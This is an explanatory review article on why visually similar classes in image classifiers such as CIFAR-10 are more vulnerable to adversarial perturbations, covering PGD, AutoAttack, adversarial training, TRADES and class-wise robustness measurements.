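# Why similar classes are more vulnerable to adversarial attack, and whether the imbalance can be removed without harming classification

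## What does it mean for one class to be easier to attack than another?

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as horse, camel and truck. Most are neural networks, which adjust their internal weights until they give the right class for a large set of labelled examples. Researchers have known for more than a decade that an attacker can make a network output the wrong class by altering a picture slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial robustness is the ability to withstand such changes. Some classes are less robust than others, and the weakest tend to be those that closely resemble another class. Making a network label a horse as a camel takes a smaller change to the picture than making it label the horse as a truck, so adding camels to the list of classes makes horses easier to attack. Robustness differs between classes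 even when each has the same number of training images, and on a standard test the gap is tens of percentage points.

### From an image to a decision

A network receives a picture as a list of numbers. Much of the research on this question uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. (Papers often divide these by 255 to get values between 0 and 1.) The network's layers turn this list into features, which are numbers that rise when some pattern is present in the picture. A feature might represent "has wheels" or "has a mane", although many learned features have no such simple name.

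The last layer turns the features into one score per class. In the notation of Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, $g(x)$ is the list of features for image $x$, and $W$ is a table of weights with one row per class. The score of class $i$ is

$$f(x)_i = \sum_j g(x)_j\, W[i,j]$$

Each feature raises or lowers a class's score according to its weight, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. The row $W[i]$ is the prototype of class $i$. A shared feature supports more than one class, while a class-specific feature supports only one. In an example from Wei and colleagues, a wheel is a shared feature because it raises the scores of both automobile and truck.

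Suppose a classifier scores a photograph of a horse 9 for horse, 7 for camel and 1 for truck. It chooses "horse", by a margin of 2 over camel and 8 over truck. The decision boundary between horse and camel is the set of images for which those two scores tie for highest, and crossing it changes the answer from horse to camel. The photograph's distance from this boundary depends on both the margin and how fast the scores change as the pixels change. Other things equal, a smaller margin means a closer boundary.

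### Adversarial examples and the perturbation limit

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, stressed that the change is a worst case rather than random noise. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) categorizes making such inputs as an evasion attack, in which the attacker targets the trained model and does not alter the training data.

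To count successes, researchers have to put a number on "slightly". Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual definition. Take an image $x$ that the classifier correctly puts in class $c$, and a perturbation limit $\varepsilon$. An adversarial example is any valid image $z$ with

$$\arg\max_k f(z)_k \neq c \quad\text{and}\quad \|z - x\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

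The left-hand condition means that some class other than $c$ now has the highest score. The right-hand condition limits the size of the change. The most common measure of size is the $\ell_\infty$ distance, the largest change to any single colour value. With the usual CIFAR-10 limit of $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the attacker may change all 3,072 values, each by at most 8 steps on the 0–255 scale. Some papers instead use the $\ell_2$ distance, the ordinary straight-line distance, which permits a large change to a few pixels if the rest change very little.

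An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, while a targeted attack has to produce one that the attacker chose beforehand. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets out the simplest version of each, a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)) \qquad\text{(untargeted)}$$

$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t)) \qquad\text{(targeted at } t\text{)}$$

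Here $\theta$ are the network's weights and $L$ is the loss, which is large when the network gives the named class a low probability. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ measures how the loss changes with each colour value. The untargeted step raises the loss on the true class $y$, and the targeted step lowers the loss on the chosen class $t$.

"Easier to attack" can therefore refer to a pair of classes or to a single class. The claim about a pair compares two targeted attacks: horse to camel needs a smaller change than horse to truck. The claim about a class compares untargeted attacks under one limit: more horses than trucks succumb at 8/255. A simple relation connects them. If $d_t(x)$ is the smallest change that gets image $x$ labelled $t$, then the smallest untargeted change is

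$$d(x) = \min_{t \neq y} d_t(x)$$

The minimum is what hurts. One close neighbour is enough to make a class weak, however far away all the others lie.

### PGD and AutoAttack

Computing $d(x)$ exactly is too expensive for a large network, so researchers search for adversarial examples instead. The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used for both testing and training. It is a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker has full knowledge of the network. It runs as follows:

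1. Start from a random point within $\varepsilon$ of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value.
3. Move each value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original or left the valid colour range.
5. Repeat from step 2 a set number of times.

In one line, with $\Pi$ for the pulling back (the "projection"):

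$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^k + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^k, y))\right)$$

For training on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size 2 with a limit of 8, enough to move a colour value most of the way across its permitted range. Their harder test used 20 steps.

PGD can only overstate robustness, because it may fail to find an adversarial example that exists. Croce and Hein give two reasons why the overstatement is sometimes large. The first is PGD's fixed step size, which suits some networks and not others. The second is the usual loss, cross-entropy, which equals $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives the true class. When $p_y$ is very close to 1, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction in which to change the input. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant has this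 effect without changing its decisions, so a network can resist PGD without being any more robust.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built in response, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses cross-entropy as its loss. The other uses a ratio of score differences, which doesn't change when the scores are rescaled, and targets up to nine wrong classes in turn (all of them on CIFAR-10). The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses a boundary, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. The result is still an upper bound on true robustness, but a tighter one, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by it. Robust accuracy measured with PGD alone is probably somewhat too high.

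### Adversarial training and TRADES

The main defence is to train on attacked images. Goodfellow and colleagues already mixed clean images with adversarial ones, which they kept regenerating against the current version of the model. Mądry and colleagues put the idea as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

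The inner maximum represents the attack, which finds the permitted change $\delta$ that raises the loss most for each training image. Training solves the outer minimum by choosing weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average. In practice, the two steps alternate. PGD perturbs a batch of images, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to classify the perturbed batch correctly, and PGD then attacks the next batch using the new weights.

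Ordinary training has to draw a boundary between points, while adversarial training has to draw it between boxes that extend $\varepsilon$ on every side of each training image. A straight line that separates the points may cut through several of the boxes, so the robust boundary generally has to bend more, and the network needs more capacity to represent it. The expectation in the formula averages the loss over all images and doesn't constrain how the remaining loss is spread across classes.

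A widely used variant, TRADES, comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split robust error into natural error (images that the classifier gets wrong without any attack) and boundary error (images that it gets right but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of a decision boundary). The TRADES loss has a term for each:

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\left[L(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L(f(x), f(x'))\right]$$

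The left-hand term rewards correct answers on clean images. The right-hand term penalises any difference between the network's output on an image and its output on the attacked version. It does not use the label, so it rewards a stable answer whether or not that answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues set the weight $1/\lambda$ to 1 or 6 in their main experiments. A higher weight pushes the boundary further from the images and puts less emphasis on clean accuracy.

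### Measuring robustness class by class

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under attack, and it means little without the attack and the limit $\varepsilon$. Researchers can compute either for a single class by counting only that class's images. Worst-class robust accuracy is the robust accuracy of the weakest class. The class gap is the difference in accuracy between the weakest class and either the strongest class or the average. The choice matters because the gap to the strongest class is always at least as large.

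A confusion matrix contains all of these figures and also shows where the errors go. Each row is a true class and each column a predicted one. Here is an invented example, with 1,000 attacked images per class:

| True class | Predicted horse | Predicted camel | Predicted truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 620 | 330 | 50 |
| Camel | 310 | 640 | 50 |
| Truck | 30 | 40 | 930 |

The diagonal holds the correct answers, so robust accuracy is 62% for horse, 64% for camel and 93% for truck, with an average of 73%. Worst-class robust accuracy is 62%. The class gap is 31 points from strongest to weakest, or 11 from average to weakest. The horse row shows that most of the lost horses became camels. Under an untargeted attack this is good evidence about which class lies closest, though not proof, since PGD tries to maximise the loss and doesn't look for the nearest boundary. (Published matrices often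 replace class names with numbers, and the numbering varies. Cat is class 4 in one paper and class 3 in another that counts from zero.)

An average can hide a very weak class. Nine classes at 60% and one at 10% average 55%, the same as ten classes at 55%. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car whose vision system does well on average but is vulnerable on the class "human". The average describes an attacker who picks classes at random, which a real attacker has no reason to do. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) therefore reports the lowest class score, and the gap between the highest and lowest, alongside the overall score.

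In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) call the ideal "equalized robustness", meaning that an attack's chance of success does not depend on the true class. They also apply the TRADES split to each class, separating the errors a classifier makes without an attack from those that only an attack causes. Part of a gap in robust accuracy between classes can be a gap in clean accuracy. If a class has 62% robust accuracy, for example, the classifier gets 38% of its images wrong under attack, but it may get 15% wrong even without one.

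### Three meanings of "similar"

Two classes can look alike to people, lie close together in pixel space, or lie close together in a model's feature space. Classes can be similar in one of these ways but not another, so each kind of similarity needs its own measurement.

The most direct way to measure how similar two classes look to people is to ask volunteers to rate pairs of pictures and average their ratings. Benz and colleagues use a method that takes less work, based on the groupings in CIFAR-100, a related dataset whose 100 classes are divided into 20 superclasses of five, such as "people" and "reptiles". These groupings are a rough measure of visual similarity because they depend more on what things are than on how they look, so one of the vehicle groups includes both rockets and lawn-mowers.

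Pixel similarity uses the same distance as the perturbation limit, $\|x - z\|_p$, either averaged over many pairs of images from two classes or taken for the closest pair, so it is in the same units as $\varepsilon$. But it is a poor guide to appearance. Shifting a photograph of a horse a few pixels sideways changes many of its colour values, while a brown horse and a brown dog on the same green lawn may be close in pixel distance.

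Similarity in a model's features usually means a cosine, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 when they have no direction in common. Benz and colleagues average the class scores over all images of one class, do the same for another class, and take the cosine between the two averages. Wei and colleagues go a level deeper. They keep the separate products $g(x)_j W[i,j]$ that add up to a class's score, average them over attacked test images of that class to get an attribution vector $A_i$, and compute

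$$C[i,j] = \frac{A_i \cdot A_j}{\|A_i\|\,\|A_j\|}$$

A high value means that the same features drive both scores.

Feature similarity is the easiest of the three to compute and the easiest to read too much into. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that distance in a network's features is a flawed guide to how alike two images look, since an adversarial example is nearly identical to its original but can be classified differently. The measure is also somewhat circular, because a model's features and its mistakes come from the same weights. It is therefore not very surprising if the model confuses classes with similar features. A link between robustness and similarity as people judge it would be more informative.

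Horse and camel are only an illustration. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck), with 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images for each. It has no camel class, so most of the measurements concern cat and dog.

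## How large is the imbalance, and does it follow visual similarity?

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy usually differs by 40 to 50 percentage points between the strongest and weakest class, and the weakest is nearly always cat. The errors broadly follow visual similarity, since models mostly misclassify attacked animals as other animals and attacked vehicles as other vehicles, but the pattern is weaker for individual pairs of classes.

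### The gap on CIFAR-10

Xu and colleagues made some of the earliest class-by-class measurements. They trained a fairly small network, a PreAct ResNet-18, once on clean images and once with PGD adversarial training, then attacked both versions with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The table gives the error rates in percent, starting with the weakest class. The last column is robust error minus clean error.

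| Class | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, adversarial training | Robust error, adversarial training | Errors only under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3 | 34.8 | 82.7 | 47.9 |
| Deer | 6.1 | 20.8 | 74.7 | 53.9 |
| Bird | 6.4 | 23.3 | 68.4 | 45.1 |
| Dog | 10.0 | 26.9 | 66.4 | 39.5 |
| Frog | 5.1 | 12.6 | 51.5 | 38.9 |
| Horse | 5.2 | 9.8 | 47.0 | 37.2 |
| Airplane | 4.0 | 11.7 | 44.9 | 33.2 |
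| Truck | 4.3 | 9.5 | 42.3 | 32.8 |
| Ship | 3.5 | 6.4 | 40.8 | 34.4 |
| Automobile | 1.8 | 6.1 | 34.3 | 28.2 |

Under attack, the adversarially trained network correctly classifies 17.3% of cats and 65.7% of automobiles, a gap of 48.4 points. Its accuracy is lower on every animal class than on any vehicle class. Among the animals, accuracy is highest on horses, and the dataset has no camel class to confuse them with.

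More than half of the gap between cat and automobile (28.7 of the 48.4 points) already exists on clean images. So an explanation has to cover both why adversarial training makes cats harder to recognise even without an attack, and why attacks succeed so often on the cats the model does recognise. If we count only the errors that need an attack, deer is weaker than cat.

Xu and colleagues got a similar picture with a larger network (a gap of 47.9 points), with attacks limited by $\ell_2$ distance, and with randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the majority answer. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, robust accuracy ran from 26.3% for the digit 8 to 61.2% for the digit 1. (SVHN has many more 1s than 8s, so similarity may not be the whole reason there.)

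### Does ordinary training produce the gap too?

Xu and colleagues say that adversarial training introduces the imbalance, and call the differences between classes in ordinary networks negligible. Benz and colleagues report an imbalance in ordinary networks as well. The numbers mostly resolve this apparent conflict.

The two groups got similar results on clean images but described them differently. Xu and colleagues' ordinary network misclassified 11.3% of cats and 1.8% of automobiles, so the error rate for cats was about six times as high. Benz and colleagues' ordinary network classified 83.7% of cats correctly, against an average of 92.9%.

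Under attack at 8/255, the ordinary network of Xu and colleagues had 0% robust accuracy on all ten classes, so no gap between them could appear. The gap reappears under a weaker attack. Benz and colleagues also tested an ordinary network on adversarial examples mild enough to leave it with 59.5% accuracy overall, and cat was again the weakest class.

The same floor appears on ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 with 40 steps of PGD. It got 94% of the images wrong, and the standard deviation of the error rate across classes was only 4.7 points. After adversarial training, the mean error fell to 70% and the standard deviation rose to 15.8. Going by those figures alone, adversarial training more than tripled the spread. But on clean images the ordinary network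 already had a standard deviation of 15.7, which adversarial training raised only to 17.8. (ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so chance alone would produce a spread of 5 or 6 points.)

Adversarial training therefore seems to amplify an existing imbalance, by an amount that depends on the dataset. Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, compared the gap between the best and worst class in ordinary networks on clean images with the gap in adversarially trained networks under attack. The gap rose from 10.8 to 52.8 points on CIFAR-10, from 30 to 44 on CIFAR-100, and from 68 to 78 on ImageNet. This comparison changes both the training and the test, so it overstates the effect of training alone. In the table above, adversarial training widens the gap on clean images from 9.5 to 28.7 points, and the attack widens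 it further.

### The same classes are weak in different models

If the imbalance came from quirks of particular networks, different networks would have different weak classes. Benz and colleagues tested this by varying the dataset, architecture and training settings. For each pair of networks, they computed the cosine similarity between the two lists of per-class accuracies. They apparently subtracted each network's average first, since raw accuracies would give a cosine near 1 for any two decent networks.

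Across architectures, every cosine was above 0.93 on CIFAR-10, above 0.83 on CIFAR-100 and above 0.88 on ImageNet. Changing the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule or the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) had even less effect, with cosines above 0.97. The main exception was MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where two small networks reached only 0.64. Networks make so few errors on MNIST that they may not have much of a pattern to share. The per-class accuracies fluctuated a lot early in training and settled later.

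Those figures describe ordinary networks on clean images. Tian and colleagues measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for four adversarial training methods under five attacks. Automobile had the highest accuracy and cat the lowest in all twenty combinations. Stronger attacks also reduced accuracy more for the weak classes. On a network trained by Mądry's method, replacing a single-step attack with PGD lowered accuracy by 9.6 points for automobile and 16.2 for cat. They suggest that more cat images lie near a decision boundary, where a better search finds more successful attacks. *TRIX* (2025) also found high attack success rates for cat and bird at a perturbation size of 8/255.

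This stability may not carry over to other tasks. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) examined models that compare images of the same place at different times and label what has changed. The vulnerable classes varied with both the dataset and the model. According to the study, a low attack success rate is not good evidence that a class is robust if the class is rare or the model hardly recognises it even without an attack.

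### Are more robust models less equal?

Shah and colleagues ran the broadest audit so far, scoring 17 CIFAR-10 models and 5 ImageNet models from RobustBench. Cat had the lowest score in 13 of the CIFAR-10 models and dog in the other 4. Automobile had the highest score in 10, horse in 5 and truck in 2.

The score is not accuracy under attack. For an image $x$ of class $y$, it is

$$g(x) = \sqrt{\pi/2}\;\max\left(p_y - \max_{j \neq y} p_j,\; 0\right)$$

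where $p_j$ is the network's confidence in class $j$, between 0 and 1. A class's score is the average of $g(x)$ over its images. Shah and colleagues use $g(x)$ as a lower bound on the $\ell_2$ change needed to alter the prediction, which they can compute without running an attack. The drawback is that confidence differs between networks for reasons unrelated to robustness. Two models in the audit have nearly the same robust accuracy on RobustBench (73.7% and 72.9%), but their average scores are 0.105 and 0.488.

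This matters for the audit's other main claim, that more robust models tend to be less equal. Shah and colleagues base it on the range from the highest to the lowest class score. But the range tends to grow whenever all the scores grow. Their tables also include a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality borrowed from economics, which corrects for this:

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |\Omega_i - \Omega_j|}{2K^2\,\bar{\Omega}}$$

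Here $\Omega_i$ is the score of class $i$, $K$ is the number of classes and $\bar{\Omega}$ is the average class score. $G$ is 0 when all classes have the same score, and multiplying every score by the same number does not change $G$.

By this measure the claim looks weak. The model with the smallest range (0.111) has class scores from 0.047 to 0.158, so its strongest class scores more than three times as high as its weakest. One of the models trained with extra data has a range almost three times as large, but its scores run from 0.335 to 0.654, so its strongest class scores about twice as high as its weakest. Its weakest class also scores higher than the first model's strongest. The three models trained with extra data have the three highest worst-class scores of all 17, and their Gini coefficients are 0.105 to 0.138, compared with 0.218 to 0.327 for the four models with the lowest robust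 accuracy.

Both sides of this comparison rely on confidence, so accuracy under attack is a useful check. Tian and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 defences with PGD. The defence with the lowest average accuracy had 52.1% overall and 25.3% on cat, with a gap of 46.3 points. The defence with the highest average had 60.7% overall and 34.5% on cat, with a gap of 44.8 points. Four models are too few to settle the matter, but these results show no sign that a higher average comes with lower accuracy on the weakest class.

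On ImageNet, the Gini coefficient falls from 0.454 in the least robust of the five audited models to 0.299 in the most robust. The range hardly changes, because in every model the weakest class scores close to zero and the strongest close to the maximum. These models are well behind the current best, with robust accuracy of 25% to 38%. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists a classifier with 62.3% under AutoAttack at the same limit of 4/255. None of the class-by-class measurements above covers vision-language models such as CLIP, which match pictures to written descriptions.

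### Where the errors go

A stable ranking suggests that something in the data makes certain classes weak. We can check whether it is similarity by looking at which classes the network confuses. Benz and colleagues found that the confusion matrix of an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 is nearly symmetric, so if one class is often mistaken for another, the reverse is also common. On CIFAR-100, most errors were between classes in the same superclass. The network confused the classes within "people" with one another, but almost never with reptiles.

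Tian and colleagues found the same two patterns under attack on six datasets. In one experiment, they attacked all 1,000 cat images in the CIFAR-10 test set with a variant of PGD that rescales the network's scores. The network still labelled 262 as cats, but it labelled 254 as dogs, 139 as frogs, 113 as deer, 82 as birds, 53 as horses and 97 as vehicles. Five of the nine wrong classes are animals, but they received 87% of the errors.

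Dog alone accounts for about a third of the errors on cat images. If every cat image misclassified as a dog had been classified correctly, cat's robust accuracy would have been 51.6%, close to this network's average of 54.6%. This overestimates the gain, since some of those images would have been misclassified as another class instead.

*Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, 2021) examined adversarial examples that fool a model other than the one they were made for. In 71% of cases, the wrong answer was among the five classes that the model had ranked highest for the unaltered image. Many untargeted attacks also led to a class with a related meaning.

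*Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (2020) also describes attacks in which the wrong label was far from the original in meaning but shared its visual patterns. Such cases were uncommon, and the top-ranked wrong labels were generally similar to the original in both meaning and appearance.

It is less clear how often the classes a model confuses also look alike to people. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images to which two robust ImageNet classifiers gave conflicting labels, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The four classifiers used to make the images agreed with people about half the time, but the design nearly guarantees this, because exactly one of the two disagreeing models matches each human choice. In a fairer test, 17 other robust models agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Robust models'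 labels therefore often match people's, but two classes that a model confuses need not look alike to people.

### Changing the similarity

Confusion matrices only show that errors are correlated with similarity. Tian and colleagues also ran experiments that changed how similar the classes were. In one, they coloured the backgrounds of MNIST digits so that some digits shared a colour. This barely reduced the accuracy of an ordinarily trained network, but under attack, an adversarially trained network tended to confuse digits that had the same background colour.

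Backgrounds matter on CIFAR-10 too. When the same group placed the test set's cats on a plain white background, cat's robust accuracy rose from 26.2% to 40.3%, while its clean accuracy rose only from 71.0% to 74.2%. The number of cats misclassified as dogs fell from 254 to 136, but the number misclassified as airplanes rose from 34 to 76, perhaps because airplanes often appear against a plain sky. How similar two classes are to a network thus depends on their backgrounds as well as the objects themselves.

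In another experiment, the researchers took 200 cat images that an attack had made a model classify as dogs, deleted all dogs from the training set, and retrained the model. The attack then failed on 119 of the images. The missing class may not explain all 119, because retraining alone changes which images an attack succeeds on. The attack still succeeded on the other 81, so removing the closest class does not always protect an image. The attack may push it into another class instead.

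### Why cat more than dog?

If cats and dogs resemble each other equally, similarity alone doesn't explain why cat is so much weaker than dog. *Towards Class-wise Robustness Analysis* (Medi, Grabinski and Keuper, 2024) measured the share of a model's errors in which images were wrongly assigned to each class. Across six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, cat and airplane had the highest shares on clean images. Under PGD at 8/255, the models still mistook many images from other classes for cats, but they classified deer correctly least often. In targeted attacks, it was also easier to make the models predict cat than deer.

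Medi and colleagues suggest that cat photographs vary so much that the region a network assigns to "cat" has a complicated shape, with a boundary close to almost every other class. That would make it easy for an attack to turn images from many classes into "cat" in the network's classification, including images from some classes that don't look much like cats.

Which class in a similar group is least robust probably also depends on where the decision boundary between them falls. Tian and colleagues moved this boundary by lowering the TRADES penalty from 6 to 0.5 for dog images only. Cat's robust accuracy rose from 26.2% to 33.6% and dog's fell from 43.0% to 34.1%, nearly closing the gap.

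## Why does an attack turn a horse into a camel more easily than into a truck?

A horse image is usually closer to the boundary between horse and camel than to the boundary between horse and truck, so a smaller change can make the network label it a camel. And when an attacker accepts any wrong class, the gradient of the loss points mostly towards classes that the network already gives a high probability, which tend to be the similar ones. Both effects follow from the arithmetic of the last layer, as an example with three classes can show. But the arithmetic concerns distances between features, while the attacker's limit applies to pixels, so measurements are also needed to show whether camel is the easier target.

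### How far away is the boundary?

Suppose the prototypes of horse, camel and truck all have length 1. The score of class $j$ is $w_j \cdot z$, where $w_j$ is the prototype and $z$ is the image's list of features. Let the horse and camel prototypes have a cosine of 0.8, and let truck have a cosine of 0 with both. (These numbers are invented.)

An ideal horse has features that coincide with the horse prototype, so it scores 1 for horse, 0.8 for camel and 0 for truck. Because the prototypes have equal length, horse and camel tie at exactly those points that are equally far from both prototypes. The nearest such point lies halfway along the straight line between the two. If the angle between the prototypes is $\theta$, that line has length $2\sin(\theta/2)$, and the distance to the boundary is

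$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|w_{\text{horse}} - w_{\text{camel}}\| = \sin(\theta/2) = \sqrt{\frac{1-\cos\theta}{2}}$$

This gives 0.316 for camel and 0.707 for truck. An attacker therefore has to move the features about 2.2 times as far to get a truck. With only horse and truck on the list of classes, the ideal horse is 0.707 from the nearest boundary. Adding camel cuts that to 0.316, although the horse itself hasn't changed. (A real network would also learn somewhat different features after the addition.)

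Real images don't sit exactly on their prototype. For these, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, give the general formula. If the network predicts class $i$, the straight-line distance from the image's features to the boundary with class $j$ is

$$d_j(z) = \frac{f_i - f_j}{\|w_i - w_j\|}$$

where $f_i$ and $f_j$ are the two scores. The numerator is the margin, and the denominator is the rate at which the margin shrinks as the features move straight towards the boundary. The ideal horse's margin over truck is five times its margin over camel (1 against 0.2), yet the distance is only 2.2 times as large. This is because the horse and camel prototypes point in similar directions, so a change that raises the camel score tends to raise the horse score too. Similarity makes the margin smaller but also makes it close more slowly. The smaller margin matters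 more.

The class with the second-highest score is therefore not always the nearest. For example, a margin of 2 over a class whose prototype is 0.63 away puts the boundary at a distance of 3.2, while a margin of 4 over a class whose prototype is 1.41 away puts it at 2.8. *DeepFool* (2015), an attack that searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier, therefore compares distances to the boundaries and not just scores. When the scores are linear in the input, that change is a straight step onto the closest boundary.

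### Which way does an untargeted attack push?

An untargeted attack only tries to raise the loss on the true class, so nothing in its instructions favours camel. The preference comes from the gradient. A network converts its scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

$$p_j = \frac{e^{s\,w_j\cdot z}}{\sum_k e^{s\,w_k\cdot z}}$$

where $s$ is a scale that sets how sharply the probabilities react to differences in score. For true class $i$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the features is

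$$\nabla_z L = s\Big[(p_i - 1)\,w_i + \sum_{j\neq i} p_j\,w_j\Big] = s\sum_{j\neq i} p_j\,(w_j - w_i)$$

The second form follows because the probabilities add up to 1, so $1 - p_i$ is the total probability of the wrong classes. Each wrong class contributes the vector from the true class's prototype to its own, multiplied by its current probability.

With $s = 5$, the ideal horse has probabilities of about 0.728 for horse, 0.268 for camel and 0.005 for truck. The arrow to camel is shorter than the arrow to truck (0.63 against 1.41), but it has about 55 times the weight, so the camel term is about 24 times as long as the truck term. The sum of the two terms is about 2 degrees off the direction to camel.

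PGD recomputes the gradient after every step, which strengthens the bias toward camel. As the features approach camel, camel's probability rises. By the time they reach the boundary, the camel term in this example is about 40 times as long as the truck term.

The strength of the preference depends heavily on the scale. With $s = 1$ the two terms are almost equally long, and with $s = 10$ the camel term is more than 1,300 times as long. Ordinary training tends to produce large scales, because once a network classifies its training images correctly, scaling up all the scores lowers the loss further. So the preference is probably strong in most trained networks, but it isn't mathematically guaranteed.

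Hou, Han and Li (2023) make this argument in general form in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*. They conclude that untargeted attacks in effect target similar classes, and they base a training method on this idea.

Their central lemma mistakenly omits the term for the true class from the gradient, which it gives as $\sum_{j\neq i} p_j w_j$ (multiplied by the derivative of the features with respect to the pixels). In the appendix to a 2022 version of the paper, Hou and colleagues justify the omission by assuming a perfect model with $p_i = 1$, but then every other probability would be 0, and so would the whole gradient. In the example above, the missing term is about as long as all the others put together.

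The conclusion still holds, but in a weaker form. The probabilities $p_j$ still set the weights, so similar classes still dominate, but camel's term is about 55 times as long as truck's under the lemma and 24 times as long under the correct gradient. Without the missing term, the attack would also be slower, because moving along the camel prototype alone raises the horse score too. The ideal horse would then have to travel a distance of 1 to reach the boundary instead of 0.316.

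The example assumed prototypes of equal length, which is nearly true in practice. Hou and colleagues measured the prototypes of three ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks, and within each network the longest was at most about 7% longer than the shortest. (If they number the classes in the dataset's usual order, cat has the shortest prototype and automobile the longest in all three networks. These are also the weakest and strongest classes, but the differences are small.)

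They also used 20 steps of PGD to attack a network trained without their method. It labelled almost half of the dog images as cats and over 40% of the cat images as dogs. If the attacked images had been spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each class would have received about 11%. These results fit the gradient and distance arguments equally well, since both predict that attacked cats will be labelled as dogs.

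The gradient is a sum, so classes other than the most similar one can also affect the perturbation. *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2021) tested adversarial examples on models other than the one they were made for. When an example fooled a second model, that model usually gave the same wrong answer as the first. But it sometimes gave a different one, even when the two models had the same architecture and starting weights. For single-step targeted attacks on STL-10, a dataset of ten classes, this happened about 20% of the time.

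Waseda and colleagues suggest that an attacked cat image can contain some features that models associate with dogs and others that they associate with frogs. A model then classifies the image as a dog or a frog depending on which features it relies on more. The wrong class therefore depends partly on the model, even if the similarity between classes narrows the options.

### Why does the same limit hurt close pairs more?

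The distances so far are for a single image. An attack causes more misclassifications in a class when more of the class's images lie within the attacker's reach of a boundary. Two bell curves show why many more images are within reach when the classes are similar.

Suppose one measurement separates two classes, and its values in each class follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The best boundary is halfway between the two averages, at a distance $m$ from each. Without an attack, the error rate is $\Phi(-m)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. An attacker who can move every point by up to $\varepsilon$ raises the error rate to $\Phi(\varepsilon - m)$. The table uses $\varepsilon = 1$.

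| | Close pair ($m = 1.5$) | Distant pair ($m = 3$) |
|---|---|---|
| Error without attack | 6.7% | 0.13% |
| Error under attack | 30.9% | 2.3% |
| Errors only under attack | 24.2 points | 2.1 points |

The attacker can move a point by up to 1 in both pairs, so the extra errors are the points that lie on the correct side of the boundary but within a distance of 1 from it. For the close pair, that strip covers a thick part of the bell curve and contains about a quarter of the class, while for the distant pair it covers only the thin tail. The attack multiplies the distant pair's errors by 17 and the close pair's by only 5, but the distant pair has almost no errors to begin with.

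The same calculation roughly reproduces the CIFAR-10 results of Xu and colleagues. We treat each class as one side of such a pair and compute its $m$ from the clean error rate of their adversarially trained network. We then move the images of every class by the same amount, 1.2 standard deviations. The predicted robust error is 79% for cat (they measured 83%), 52% for frog (52%) and 36% for automobile (34%). The predictions are within 6 points of the measured values for nine of the ten classes. The exception is deer, with 65% predicted and 75% measured.

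This is only a rough check, because the value of 1.2 was fitted to the data and a real class has nine neighbours instead of one. But it suggests that the spread in clean error accounts for most of the spread in robust error. The same push moves more images across a boundary in classes whose images already lie near one. The calculation doesn't show why those images lie near a boundary, and similarity is only one possible reason.

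### Attacks use the same directions as classification

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, found that a network is most vulnerable to attack along the same directions in pixel space that it uses to classify images.
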